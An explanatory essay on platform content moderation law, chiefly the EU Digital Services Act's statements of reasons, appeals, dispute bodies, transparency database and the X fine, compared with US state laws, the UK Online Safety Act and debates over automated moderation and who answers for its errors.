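Suppose a disabled woman in Ireland greets her friends with the post "Morning, cripples!". A classifier mistakes it for hate speech, and the platform halves the post's score in its ranking system. No employee has looked at the post, and the woman notices only that fewer friends reply.

Article 3 of the Act (Council of the EU, 2022) covers what happened to her. It defines content moderation to include demotion as well as removal and account suspension, "whether automated or not".

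Article 14 requires platforms to explain clearly in their terms of service what restrictions they impose and how they use algorithms and human review. They must also enforce those terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and take account of users' rights, such as freedom of expression. The woman could argue that it is disproportionate to treat a greeting among friends like an attack by a stranger. But the article sets no maximum error rate, so a single mistake by a classifier would hardly prove a breach.

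Article 17 requires the platform to give her a statement of reasons by the day the restriction begins, even if she does not ask for one. The table lists the information the statement must contain, with an invented notice for her post as an example.

| Required information | Example |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | "We are showing your post lower in feeds across the EU for as long as it is online." |
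| The facts, and whether someone reported the post | "Nobody reported it. It contains the word 'cripples'." |
| The use of automation | "Software found the post and made the decision." |
| The rule, and why the post breaks it | "Our hateful conduct rule bans slurs against disabled people. We took the word as an insult." |
| Ways to contest the decision | "You can appeal to us, go to a certified dispute body or go to court." |

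With this notice, she would know to say in an appeal that she is disabled herself and was talking to friends. A notice that read only "Your post violates our terms" would not give her a specific reason to dispute.

The platform does not have to provide a statement for deceptive commercial spam or when it has no contact details for the user. Orders from public authorities follow a separate notice procedure.

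A larger gap is that Article 17 applies only if a platform restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. If the ranking system shows the greeting to fewer people because it predicts that few will like it, the platform owes no individual explanation. Article 27 requires the platform only to describe the main ranking factors in general terms.

Borderline content falls between these cases because, by definition, it breaks no rule. A platform could argue that it demotes such posts as part of ordinary ranking. A user could reply that the Act defines terms and conditions as all clauses governing the relationship, "irrespective of their name or form", so a published guideline on demotion counts as one of the terms. The Act's text does not settle the question, which matters because Meta says it now handles borderline posts through personalised ranking.

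### Appeals to the platform

Under Article 20, the woman has at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge. People who report a post have the same right if the platform leaves it up. Small companies don't have to offer these appeals, but they must still give reasons for their decisions.

Under EU law, a platform may not decide appeals "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Meta's software removed the post with footage from Al-Shifa Hospital and then rejected the appeal. Rejecting an EU user's appeal this way would break the rule.

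The rule still allows very light supervision. A language model could draft 500 verdicts and an employee could approve them in an hour, at about seven seconds each. The Act's introductory text refers to "human review where automated means are used", which suggests someone should consider the individual case, but it sets no minimum effort. The lack of a minimum will matter more as platforms hand other review work to language models.

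Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

The 30% covers only decisions that users chose to appeal, so it is not the error rate for moderation as a whole. Suppose a platform makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. Users appeal 60 of the wrong decisions and 140 of the correct ones. If the platform reverses exactly the 60 wrong ones, it reverses 30% of appeals and leaves 440 mistakes uncorrected.

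Appeals also appear to be rare. The public database recorded about 3.8 billion decisions in one six-month period. At that rate, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, and users would have appealed roughly 1% of them. The true share could be quite different, since the volume changes over time and many of the decisions concern product listings. Still, appeals led to 50 million reversals, so the right to appeal has practical value, though the reversals are weak evidence about the decisions nobody contested.

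### Outside dispute bodies

A user can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays all the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless they acted in bad faith.

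Some platforms may suspect that bodies funded this way have an incentive to attract customers by ruling for users. The Act tries to prevent this by banning pay that depends on the outcome and limiting what each body charges platforms to its own costs.

In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The European Commission describes this as "restoring content and accounts", but platforms do not have to follow the rulings. Article 24 requires platforms to report the share of rulings they carry out, which would be a better measure of what users gain.

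Overturn rates also depend on who brings the cases. For example, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70% of the decisions in disputes over hate speech that platforms had refused to remove. Courthouse News reports that campaign groups such as Slovakia's digiQ and Poland's NEVER AGAIN Association submitted large batches of complaints about racist and antisemitic posts. Specialists who select clear violations will probably win more often than ordinary users.

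Platforms must deal with dispute settlement bodies in good faith, and regulators may look into a company that repeatedly withholds evidence. If a body rules for the user because the platform sent no evidence, the case counts as an overturned decision even though nobody has shown that the decision was wrong.

For the woman with the demoted greeting, a ruling after 90 days would come far too late to restore the post's audience, but it could still be useful if it led the platform to change its rule or classifier. A user whose account has disappeared has much more to gain, because an account keeps its value for longer than a post. Users can also go to court at any stage, even before trying the other routes.

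### What the public can see

Article 15 requires platforms to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. The report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools, but Article 15 does not define either term. A platform could report how many automated removals it reversed on appeal, which would leave out the mistakes nobody appealed and the violations its software missed.

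Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report on their moderation every six months. Article 42 requires them to give the accuracy of their automated moderation and the number of human moderators for each official EU language. Outsiders should therefore be able to track how far language models are replacing human reviewers in those languages. Platforms don't have to report these figures for Arabic, Turkish or Russian, although many people in the EU speak them.

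Article 24 requires a public database of statements of reasons, which provides more detail. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) collected 156 million statements from social media platforms in two months and found large differences between platforms.

*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that most of the decisions were automated and applied uniformly across the EU and associated countries. Across all platforms in the database, only 43% of recent decisions were fully automated. The two results cover different companies and periods, and a count that includes partly automated decisions will be higher than one limited to fully automated decisions.

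According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms of service rather than responding to reports of illegal content. One would expect this enforcement to be uniform, because a company can apply the same terms everywhere even though national speech laws differ.

The share of decisions that restrict visibility is harder to interpret, because the term "restrictions of the visibility" in Article 17 covers removal and blocked access as well as demotion. A large total could consist almost entirely of removals, so anyone looking for demotions has to count them separately.

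### Vague and inconsistent entries

Critics often say that the database produces completed forms but little understanding of platforms' decisions. The entry format has 35 fields, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). Platforms must choose one of 17 broad categories, three of which are catch-alls, but can leave the fields for a more specific category blank. Most entries cite a breach of the terms of service and give no further reason.

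Article 17 requires statements of reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and to give users enough information to contest the decision. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* notes that the law provides no benchmark for this precision, which leaves each platform to set its own standard. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites earlier research that found social media platforms met the formal requirements but omitted many informative optional details.

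*Record Sufficiency* (2026) graded 25 published statements, one per platform, against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve. Only five recorded "no" for whether the platform also considered the content illegal. Someone reading the other 20 could not be sure that the person who posted the content had broken only the platform's own rules.

The sample is tiny, with one statement per platform, and a language model did the initial grading, which the paper's author then checked. The study also examined the public copies rather than the notices users received, which may give more detail, particularly because the public copies must not contain personal data. The research on the database is therefore good evidence about public scrutiny but weaker evidence about whether users understand decisions.

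Some database entries also contradict what the same companies publish elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes studies in which Facebook and Instagram disclosed extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but none in the database. X disclosed some automation in its reports but no automated decisions in the database.

The Commission has since introduced standard templates for the reports, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the two sources again and found that they still disagreed about automation. Some of the remaining difference may come from how the categories were matched, because the comparison required grouping partly and fully automated database entries together.

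The forms are still useful despite these failures. Researchers could find the contradictions only because platforms had to report the same activity twice. A standard format also lets researchers compare hundreds of millions of decisions, which would be impossible with free text alone. But a format suited to counting will rarely show why a particular joke or greeting broke a rule.

Language models could write fuller explanations of moderation decisions at little cost, but these would help users only if they gave the real reasons, and they may not.

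### Danny Mekić against X

For users, a vague notice is still better than none. X gave Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal scholar and privacy activist, no notice when it restricted his account in October 2023. Mekić had posted criticism of a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material. Other users then told him they were having trouble finding his account, which no longer appeared in X's search suggestions.

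Mekić emailed X several times. A month later, X sent a general statement about its automated checks for child sexual exploitation but did not confirm that it had restricted him. Its lawyers confirmed the restriction only in January 2024. X's systems had wrongly associated a post about the proposed law with child abuse, and the company had lifted the restriction after a review.

Mekić sued in Amsterdam without a lawyer, using the European small claims procedure. X argued that appearing in search was not an essential part of its service and that its terms allowed it to limit features. It also said that explaining restrictions on such a scale would be a disproportionate burden.

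The court rejected these arguments in July 2024. It found X's terms unfair in allowing the company to suspend parts of a paid service without giving a reason. It also noted that Mekić's roughly 20,000 followers were a small fraction of X's roughly 64 million users, so his visibility to non-followers mattered. On the burden, Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, explains that Article 17 contains no general exception for proportionality. Platforms must also send the statement of reasons without waiting for the user to ask.

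The court awarded Mekić $1.87, the value of his subscription during the restriction, and required X to give him a proper point of contact. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the court did not order X to explain the restriction because he had learned the reasons by then. The sum is too small to deter a large company, but the ruling confirmed that platforms must give reasons for a hidden restriction on search.

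His experience also casts doubt on X's entries in the public database. X told him that automated systems had caused the restriction, yet early studies of the database found that X was reporting no automated decisions.

A demotion would have been harder to prove than a disappearance from search. Leerssen therefore thinks individual lawsuits need support from regulators, auditors and researchers with access to internal data.

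Data protection law gives users another way to obtain evidence. Mekić requested his personal data from X under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in a separate case the Amsterdam court ordered the company to provide it or pay €4,000 a day. X released notes from its internal moderation system with large parts blacked out, and appealed.

Courts can also award larger sums under the GDPR. A Belgian court awarded the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279.03 over Meta's wrongful and undisclosed restrictions. That case predates the Digital Services Act, so it does not show how much a court would award for a missing statement of reasons.

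### Does disclosure help people evade moderation?

X defended the redactions in Mekić's data by saying that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets about its moderation, spam filters and advertising. Notices to users could also reveal how moderation works. If a platform tells users about every demotion, a spammer can post 20 versions of a message and keep the one that wasn't demoted.

Telling users about a restriction can help them reword their posts to evade the classifier. This risk is greater for demotion than for removal, because people who aren't told about a demotion may not realize they need to change their wording. Delaying the notice would slow their attempts to find wording that avoids detection, but Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide a statement of reasons by the day the restriction starts.

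The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the objection in the data case in April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the unredacted notes and assessed each part separately. X could not explain how showing this user the labels on his content would help him get around its systems, and the court held that a general risk of evasion was not enough.

It did let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because they could show bot operators how quickly its systems respond. Giving Mekić the day of each action was enough. X could also leave out employees' names. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) summarises the ruling as granting full access and omits these two exceptions.

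This seems a sensible answer to the objection, because it tells the user what happened while protecting information that would help an attacker. The court could take this approach because the GDPR allows exceptions to protect the rights of others. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act has no such balancing test, but a statement of reasons requires much less detail than a user's full internal record. It has to name the rule and the facts, but it doesn't have to disclose the classifier's threshold.

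The Act's exception for deceptive commercial spam covers some of the most obvious cases of evasion, but not a determined harasser who uses notices to find an insult the software misses. Leerssen accepts that disclosure can help evaders but considers excessive transparency a distant problem, because platforms so often fail to explain restrictions at all.

### Researchers' access and the fine on X

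Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access to very large platforms' data. One kind lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Their studies could use records of demotions, which outside audits of visibility lack. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

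The second kind of access, under Article 40(12), covers data anyone can already see on the platform. Researchers at non-profit organisations can qualify without working at a university. Neither kind is meant for a user who wants to know why one post reached fewer people.

X's treatment of researchers was one reason for the first fine under the Act. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches:

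- X sold blue checkmarks in a way that misled users into thinking it had verified who was behind an account (Article 25).
- Its register of advertisements was incomplete and difficult to use (Article 39).
- It obstructed researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)).

None of these findings concerned whether X had removed too much or too little content. A separate part of the investigation, on illegal content and information manipulation, was still open when the Commission announced the fine.

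The Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives made the decision public in January 2026. In *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) reports that X approved no application for research access before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications as of May 2024. X turned some researchers down only because they were based outside the EU, although their projects concerned risks within it.

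X let the researchers it accepted collect up to a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's former academic programme had allowed. X's terms also banned scraping, the automated copying of public pages. According to the Commission, researchers could not properly study how X's recommendations work without scraping.

Courts have also enforced the duty. In February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give researchers public data on posts about Hungary's April election, including their reach and engagement, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026). Researchers can use such data to see which posts spread, but not whether X's ranking system had demoted the others.

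Other investigations concern the moderation of individual posts more directly than the fine on X did. In January 2026 the Commission extended its inquiry into X's recommender systems and opened a new one into its AI tool Grok (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). It has also been investigating whether Facebook and Instagram properly explain their demotion of political content. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view, which is not a finding of a breach, that Meta's appeal systems did not adequately let users explain themselves or submit evidence.

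### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly sought public disclosure rather than explanations for individual users. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether and how their terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment, and how many posts in each category they had acted on.

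X sued, arguing that the law compelled it to speak about controversial subjects and pressured it to remove lawful posts. California replied that it was asking only for facts about a company's own rules, much as states require businesses to disclose facts about their products. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with X on the reports about these categories, reasoning that a company would have to express a view on what counts as hate speech or disinformation. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce that part of the law, but the duty to publish terms of service remained.

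New York passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in December 2024. X challenged it in June 2025, arguing that it repeated the provisions California had lost. The Ninth Circuit's decision does not bind courts in New York.

The Santa Clara Principles are voluntary transparency standards for platforms. Digital rights groups and academics published them in 2018, and a dozen large companies, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, later endorsed them. Under the principles, companies should publish numbers, notify affected users and offer appeals. A 2021 revision added that companies should disclose how accurate their automated tools are and how accuracy differs between languages, including those that are not official EU languages. Users cannot enforce the principles, however, and a company's endorsement does not show that it follows them.

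| | Digital Services Act | California and New York laws, as passed | Santa Clara Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the affected user | Required | Not required | Recommended |
| Appeal | Required, not decided by software alone | Not required | Recommended, with human review |
| Reports | Decisions, appeals and accuracy of tools | Definitions of disputed categories and action taken | Decisions, appeals and accuracy of tools |
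| Maximum penalty | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | $15,000 per violation per day | None |

X's objection to California's categories could also apply to the EU database, which makes platforms sort their decisions under headings they did not choose. A company may think a post is merely rude but have to file it under harmful speech. EU law does not treat this as compelled speech in the way American courts do.

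The objection is weaker when platforms must disclose only numbers. A company can report how many posts it demoted, and how many of those decisions it reversed, without endorsing anyone's definition of hatred. Officials can still use such figures to press a company to remove more, but without them the public has to rely on whatever the company chooses to reveal.

Individual notices also avoid the problem of categories, because the platform explains its own rule in its own words. But they are more work for platforms. Florida and Texas both passed laws in 2021 that required platforms to explain removals to users. One federal appeals court held that Florida's requirement of a "thorough rationale" was probably too burdensome, pointing out that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in three months. Another appeals court upheld the Texas law. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases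 back without deciding whether requiring explanations unduly burdens platforms' speech.

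## Who should decide, and who should answer for mistakes?

Platforms make almost all moderation decisions themselves. The dispute is over who should be able to overrule them: courts, regulators, independent panels or users.

### The platform as editor

In the United States, newspaper editors choose which letters to print, and no official may order them to print others. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court extended this reasoning to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

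The case concerned the Florida and Texas laws of 2021, which restricted moderation as well as requiring explanations. Texas barred large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint, after its governor accused the companies of silencing conservatives. The state's lawyer told the Court that a platform could remove every post about al-Qaeda but could not remove only the posts that supported it. The majority found that a company that arranges other people's posts under its own rules is expressing itself, much as parade organisers do when they choose who marches.

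The formal ruling was narrower. The Court sent both cases back, without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, such as direct messages.

One objection is that a handful of companies have far more power over speech than any parade organiser. Blackwell also points out how much depends on the owner. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he halved its workforce and reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts, and the average proportion of hate speech quadrupled within weeks. The Court replies that government control over the balance of opinion would be worse. Governments can still use competition law against overly powerful companies.

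### When software makes the choice

The majority said it was not ruling on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote the majority needed for this part of the opinion, said that an algorithm carries out people's choice when they decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build it to find them. She thought it less clear that any person has made a choice the Constitution protects when people ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model works out what that means. Three other justices also questioned whether the Constitution protects such decisions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*.

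Most systems fall between Barrett's two examples. A model that applies Meta's 26,000 words of policy mostly carries out decisions made by Meta's staff. A platform with a one-line prompt leaves many more decisions to the model's maker. Fasching and Lelkes's comparison of seven systems found that their judgements differ widely when nobody supplies a definition. If courts adopt Barrett's distinction, companies that write detailed rules could have stronger protection than those that leave the judgement to a model.

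### Duties set by law

Supporters of regulation focus on the people harmed by posts, many of whom never agreed to the platform's terms. They think an elected parliament should set minimum duties for platforms.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to use proportionate systems to keep users from encountering the most serious illegal content, including terrorist content and content that stirs up racial hatred. Platforms must also take down illegal content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act does not cover most lawful falsehoods shown to adults.

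Ofcom's first codes of practice under the Act, in force since March 2025, recommend hash matching for known images of child sexual abuse. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content and to intimate images shared without consent. It also proposed that some platforms use software to find new material, such as fraud and encouragement of suicide.

Critics object that liability rewards over-removal. Suppose leaving up an illegal post costs a company L on average, and removing a lawful one costs it W. If p is the probability that a post is illegal, the cheaper choice is to remove the post when

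p > W / (W + L)

If the two costs are equal, the company removes posts that are more likely to be illegal than lawful. If L is nine times W, it removes anything with more than a 10% chance of being illegal, including posts that are very probably lawful.

Defenders reply that Ofcom penalises failures of a platform's systems, so a single missed post should bring little penalty. The Act also requires platforms to consider freedom of expression and to hear complaints about wrongful removals. But a company cannot know in advance how many misses Ofcom will accept, and a terrorist video that stays up attracts more attention than a lawful post that is removed. The research on Germany's similar law did not measure how much lawful speech was lost, so it does not settle the question.

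In July 2026 EFF advised lawmakers not to require automated moderation, either explicitly or in effect. That advice is hardest to defend for copies of known abuse images and much easier to defend for hate speech, where software would have to infer what the author meant.

### Judging systems instead of posts

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in the Harvard Law Review in 2022 that regulators pay too much attention to individual posts. Earlier choices about staffing, design and thresholds shape millions of decisions, and correcting one mistake does not fix its cause. Douek proposed separating the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying, keeping records of outsiders' contacts with platforms about moderation, and auditing the results.

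Suppose a platform wrongly removes 900,000 posts a year and restores 100,000 of them on appeal. If a regulator makes it cut its mistakes by a third, 300,000 people are spared, most of whom would never have appealed. But 600,000 people still lose a post, and a lower error rate does not help a shopkeeper whose business page was wrongly removed. Critics therefore fear that judging whole systems would leave individuals without redress.

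A law can provide both. The European Union requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and undergo independent audits, and it also gives individual users a right to appeal. But these risks include negative effects on "civic discourse", a phrase broad enough to give regulators considerable influence over lawful speech.

### Independent review

An independent panel could make decisions without serving the company's profits or the government's interests. The Oversight Board judges Meta's decisions by international human rights standards, under which a restriction on speech must follow a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate.

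In its paper on automation, the Board accepts that a platform of Meta's size needs software to find violations. It objects to enforcement that relies solely on tools that handle context poorly. It wants companies to consult human rights experts early in the design, keep testing how the tools affect the users most at risk, and stop judging the tools mainly by their results in English.

A review panel can hear only a tiny fraction of appeals. If Meta kept receiving seven million hate speech appeals a month, as it did in February 2024, a panel that decided 100 cases a year would hear roughly one in 840,000.

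The Board responds that one case can change the whole system. In one example, Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny called someone a "cowardly bot". The Board overturned the removal, and its recommendation led to the alerts that let users reword a post before publishing it. Over 12 weeks in 2023, 17 million posts triggered an alert about bullying and harassment. The figure does not show how many of those posts Meta would otherwise have removed by mistake.

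Another limit is that Meta funds the Board. It does so through a trust, which protects members from pressure over a particular ruling but not from a future decision by Meta to stop contributing. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations.

### Filters chosen by users

In 2020 Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed letting users choose filters from independent companies, so that no platform would decide for everyone. Bluesky's labelling services work similarly. EU law requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Fabbri reports that the Dutch group Bits of Freedom won a court case that made Meta change Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands to comply.

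A filter protects the person reading the feed, but not the target of a post. If someone publishes a woman's address and urges others to visit her at night, she can hide the post from her own feed, but others can still see it and come. Filters also do little against false claims, because people who believe in a fake cure are unlikely to hide posts about it.

Platforms could remove threats and illegal content for everyone and let each user choose whether to see insults and swearing. That would address much of the objection, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a threat.

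### Is there a right to be seen?

X's slogan "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" rests on a claim about rights. The researcher Renée DiResta had made a similar distinction in Wired in 2018. The argument runs:

1. A right to speak is not a right to an audience.
2. Every ranked feed puts some posts above others, so no post has a natural amount of reach.
3. People can still find a demoted post if they look for it.
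4. Demotion therefore takes away nothing to which the author had a right.

Nobody has to listen, but human rights law also protects people's right to receive information. Someone who follows an account has asked to see its posts, so hiding them interferes with the follower's choice as well as the author's.

Platforms have to rank posts too, since a feed has room for only a tiny fraction of those available. That does not make every reason for demoting a post acceptable, just as a student with no right to a particular mark can still object if the examiner deducts marks for political opinions.

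Whether people can still find a demoted post depends on the platform. A newspaper's subscribers know where to look, but most views on TikTok come from recommendations. When X restricted Danny Mekić's account, even people searching for it had trouble finding it. The argument is therefore convincing when a platform announces the demotion and applies a published rule, as long as followers and people searching can still see the post. It is much less convincing when the platform keeps the demotion secret.

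Critics reply that speech is suppressed if nobody sees it. The Texas law reflects this view by including "de-boost" in its definition of censorship. The Oversight Board took a more moderate position on a video of hostages kidnapped from Israel in October 2023. Meta had restored the video with a warning screen but kept it out of recommendations. The Board said this exclusion might be disproportionate for posts that call attention to human rights abuses.

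The critics' claim, taken literally, would mean that almost every post is suppressed, because most posts reach few people under any ranking. The claim is far stronger when a government demands the demotion. A company can say it is exercising its own editorial judgement, but an official who orders it to hide a post is restricting someone else's speech.

### Do European rules censor Americans?

In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreign officials accused of censoring Americans. TIME's *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media 'Censorship'* quotes Rubio's objection to demands that American platforms adopt "global content moderation policies". In December, 18 days after the European Commission fined X, the State Department barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against disinformation. *US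 bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules* (Bahgat, 2025) reports that Breton called the ban a "witch hunt".

The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by its Republican staff, sets out the American case. Large platforms mostly use one set of rules worldwide, so a change made to satisfy EU officials also affects Americans. According to TikTok documents cited in the report, the company changed its global guidelines in 2024 mainly to comply with the Digital Services Act. The changes included a rule on coded statements that "normalize inequitable treatment". Google staff wrote that the company didn't really have a choice about joining supposedly voluntary EU initiatives. In August 2024, Breton warned Musk before a live interview with Donald Trump on X that the EU might act if harmful content from the interview spread to Europe.

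Kaye (2026), a former UN expert on freedom of expression, rejects the charge entirely in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*. Kaye says that Europe was responding to years of hatred and incitement online and that its rules do not discriminate by viewpoint.

In *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, House Judiciary Committee Democrats respond to a July 2025 report in which Republicans said EU officials had treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The Democrats point out that the phrase came from a training scenario in which someone also captioned a picture of a woman in a hijab "Terrorist in disguise" and repeatedly harassed a 16-year-old girl. They also say companies are free to use separate rules for Europe, and cite European Commission figures showing that official orders account for less than 0.001%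 of removals. Platforms make more than 99% of moderation decisions under their own terms.

The 99% figure does not rebut the Republicans' main complaint, because if officials persuade a company to change its terms, every later removal under those terms counts as the company's own decision. TikTok's documents are good evidence that EU law influenced its global rules, but weaker evidence that the law required those particular rules, since companies may go further than necessary to avoid fines, a risk the Democrats acknowledge. Breton's letter is harder to defend, and the Commission distanced itself from it.

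The fine on X is poor evidence of censorship, because it concerned checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data. In September 2026 the United States asked to support X's challenge to the fine at the EU's General Court. The US Department of Justice focuses on jurisdiction and objects that the Commission held Musk and separate American companies liable (*United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission had applied a principle from competition law that a parent company answers for a subsidiary it controls. Its spokesperson said it was ready to defend the decision and that the EU had a "sovereign right" to protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

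Nearly half of the companies covered by the EU's strictest rules are not American. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, had broken the Act.

But the Commission has made its position harder to defend by refusing to publish its decision on X. According to Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, the Commission said publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. The public could read the evidence only because the Commission's American critics released it.

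### Pressure to remove and pressure to keep

American officials also put pressure on platforms. AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech-Savvy Justice Barrett* explains that *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) concerned officials' attempts to get platforms to remove or demote posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not sufficiently linked the harm they feared to the officials' actions, and it did not decide when persuasion becomes unlawful coercion.

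Texas and Florida pressed platforms to leave posts up. The Trump administration opposes foreign demands for removal but has requested removals itself. In October 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Facebook had removed a group page about immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company.

Automation could make this kind of pressure more effective. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* warns that automated systems concentrate power over how platforms respond to governments. A company that relies on thousands of reviewers has to retrain them when it changes a rule, and some may object or tell a journalist. If the company uses a language model instead, one employee can change the rule for every new post by adding a sentence to the prompt. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a record of prompt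 changes, which would help outsiders notice such pressure if platforms published the record and included who had asked for each change.

### Who answers for a language model's mistake?

Consider again the footage of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, which Meta wrongly removed in 2023. A classifier made that decision, but suppose a language model had applied the written policy and given the post a score of 0.80. Suppose also that the platform normally removed posts above 0.95 but had lowered the threshold to 0.70 during the conflict. Four parties could have prevented the mistake:

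| Who | What could have kept the post up |
|---|---|
| Author of the rule | A clear exception for footage that informs the public about a war |
| Maker of the model | Better training and testing on footage from conflicts |
| Platform that sets the threshold | Keeping it at 0.95, or sending posts between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer |
| Reviewer who approves the removal | Watching the footage and rejecting the model's verdict |

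Each of them could blame the other three. That would have been difficult in the real case, because Meta wrote the rule, ran the classifier and lowered the threshold, and no reviewer saw the post. Responsibility is harder to trace when a platform buys its model from one company and hires its reviewers through another. Blackwell lists OpenAI and Hive among the AI suppliers, and Accenture and TaskUs among the outsourcing firms.

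The platform should answer to the user, because it chooses the model, the threshold and the reviewers, and only it can restore a removed post. The platform can seek compensation from the model's maker if the maker hid a known weakness, such as poor results in Hindi, but it cannot blame the maker if the maker disclosed the weakness and the platform used the model for Hindi anyway.

The reviewer is the easiest person to blame and often has the least control. A reviewer who must approve a verdict every few seconds can't watch a one-minute video. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control.

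In July 2026, EFF recommended that companies use automation to help moderators rather than replace them, disclose when they use it, and audit it for bias, especially in conflict zones and less-resourced languages. It said companies should also publish assessments of how automation affects human rights and check that outside suppliers follow the same principles. Users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and a person should promptly decide the appeal. EFF also asked policymakers not to dictate platforms' design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular speech.

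If a human had decided the appeal, a person would have reconsidered the Al-Shifa post. At one minute per case, seven million appeals a month would require about 730 reviewers, each working 160 hours a month. At five minutes per case, enough to watch a short video and consider the user's explanation, they would require about 3,650. Meta has reported a safety and security team of 40,000, so human review of these appeals would be expensive but feasible.
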